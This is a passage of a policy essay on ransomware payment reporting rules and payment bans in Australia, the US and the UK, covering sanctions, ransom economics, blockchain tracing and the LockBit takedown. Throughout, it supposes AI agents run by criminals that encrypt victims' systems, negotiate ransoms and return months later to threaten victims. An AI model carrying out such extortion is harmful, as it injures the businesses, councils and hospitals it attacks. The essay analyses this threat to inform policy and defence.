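Australian victims must also report a ransom payment that someone else makes on their behalf. The explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* refers to a "payment or benefit", so a victim can't avoid reporting by giving the extortionist something other than money. Victims have 72 hours to report from when the payment is made or when they learn of it, according to guidance from the Department of Home Affairs. The department moved to active enforcement in January 2026.

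iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* reports fines of up to A$19,800 for failing to comply, a small sum beside the $400,000 median payment among Coveware's clients. The law also restricts the use of information about individual payments. That may encourage honest reporting, but it limits what outside researchers can learn about whether ransoms are rising.

The US rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is more than a year late. It went to the White House for review on 1 October, and for now only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final text is not public, and the law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it is unclear how far CISA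 has changed its original proposal.

These rules could miss much of the growth that agents cause. A British haulier with 180 employees would probably be large enough to report, but a garage with eight would not, and cheap agents make businesses like the garage worth extorting. The information collected matters too. CISA's new form describes attackers' activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, which doesn't cover pricing or negotiation. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that reporting should serve defined policy purposes. To measure agents' part in extortion, governments would need the negotiation log, the demand, the settlement and the contact addresses.

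Sanctions law already prohibits some payments. The US Treasury warned in 2021 guidance that a company can face civil penalties for paying a sanctioned person even if it didn't know who was getting the money. A prompt report to law enforcement counts strongly in the company's favour. Martin reports that UK authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Agents make these laws harder to apply, because a new operator with no known name is hard to match to a sanctions list.

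### The case for a ban

Paying a ransom can be the best choice for one victim but harm others by funding further attacks, which is one reason to ban payments. A ban also gives criminals more reason to believe a council that says it won't pay. If they believe it, councils become less attractive targets.

Automation weakens the deterrent effect of a ban on ransom payments, unless almost nobody pays, because it lowers the cost of an attack. Suppose a ban reduces the chance that a council pays from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. If a human gang spends $2,000 on each case, the settlement it needs to break even rises from about $13,000 to $200,000. If an agent handles each case for $20, the break-even settlement rises from about $130 to only $2,000. Ignoring the cost of gaining access, the ban would probably deter the human gang but might not deter the agent's operator.

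For the ban to deter criminals, they also need to know whom it covers. Martin reports that the UK government will tell organisations if it classes them as critical infrastructure but won't publish the full list, and that a spokesperson didn't answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which victims are covered. An agent could look up a victim's legal status before encrypting anything, which would strengthen the deterrent. But an operator who lets his agent attack whatever it can reach gains little from checking, and the council still suffers the attack.

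One of the main objections to banning ransom payments is that victims may pay anyway and conceal it. A hospital that pays illegally has a reason to hide the attack from the police, and the extortionist can then threaten to reveal the payment. Bryan Vorndran, who then led the FBI's cyber division, warned US senators about this in 2021. An AI agent makes the problem worse because it can keep a complete record and return to the victim months later with little effort.

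Harm to patients is a more serious objection. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* points out that attacks on critical services could last longer if victims can't pay. When the Conti group attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, the government refused to pay, and the group supplied a decryption key for free within a week. Even with the key, full recovery took about four months, and it might have taken much longer without it.

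Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* describes the risk that criminals will turn to private companies outside the ban. This is most likely when attackers choose which of many compromised networks to extort, a choice that agents make easier. If attackers extort every network they enter, private companies would face about as many attacks as before, and public bodies would still be attacked.

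No published study appears to show whether the bans on ransom payments in North Carolina and Florida reduced attacks. Comparing incident counts from before and after the bans wouldn't isolate their effect, because ransomware was changing everywhere at the same time. Many UK central government departments are already barred from paying ransoms, yet Mondaq describes the deterrent effect as untested.

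A ban's wording also determines whether it covers data-only extortion. North Carolina's law refers to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, so it may not cover a demand for payment only to keep stolen data private. Florida's definition of a ransomware incident includes demands for payment to prevent publication. The UK announcement describes ransomware as software used to encrypt or steal data, which suggests a broader ban, but its scope will depend on the bill.

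### Making payments harder to keep

Police can sometimes recover a ransom by following it on the blockchain. In 2021 the US Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid about a month earlier. Investigators traced the money to an address whose private key the FBI held. More often, investigators have to wait until the money reaches an exchange that can freeze it, so victims should report the payment address immediately, even where the law allows them 72 hours.

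Agents could make tracing payments more productive. An operator who collects from hundreds of victims leaves more transactions to connect, and one mistake can link many of them. But police are less likely to pursue a single $1,000 payment than a $1 million one, so small victims are less likely to get their money back.

The operation against LockBit in February 2024 is the best example of how police can damage a gang's reputation. The UK's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners seized the group's servers, obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also took over its leak site and used it to publish information about LockBit, including evidence that the gang had kept data victims had paid it to delete. In May the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned the man they named as its leader, which made paying LockBit legally risky.

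By then, according to the National Crime Agency, average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 per cent and active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The 194 seems to include everyone who had used the service up to February, so the comparison exaggerates the loss of affiliates. Chainalysis reported that payments to the group fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. Total ransomware payments fell by roughly 30 per cent over the full year, so a general decline probably explains only part of LockBit's losses.

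LockBit was back online within days, and some of its affiliates moved to other services. The operation did lasting damage to LockBit's brand, but by 2025 the number of victims that ransomware groups claimed was rising sharply again.

Such operations could be more effective if many agents depend on one service for keys and negotiation, because seizing its servers would stop them all and might help their victims recover. They could be less effective against a lone operator running an open-weight model on his own computer, who has no affiliates to frighten and no brand to discredit. But the lack of a brand also gives victims less reason to pay him.
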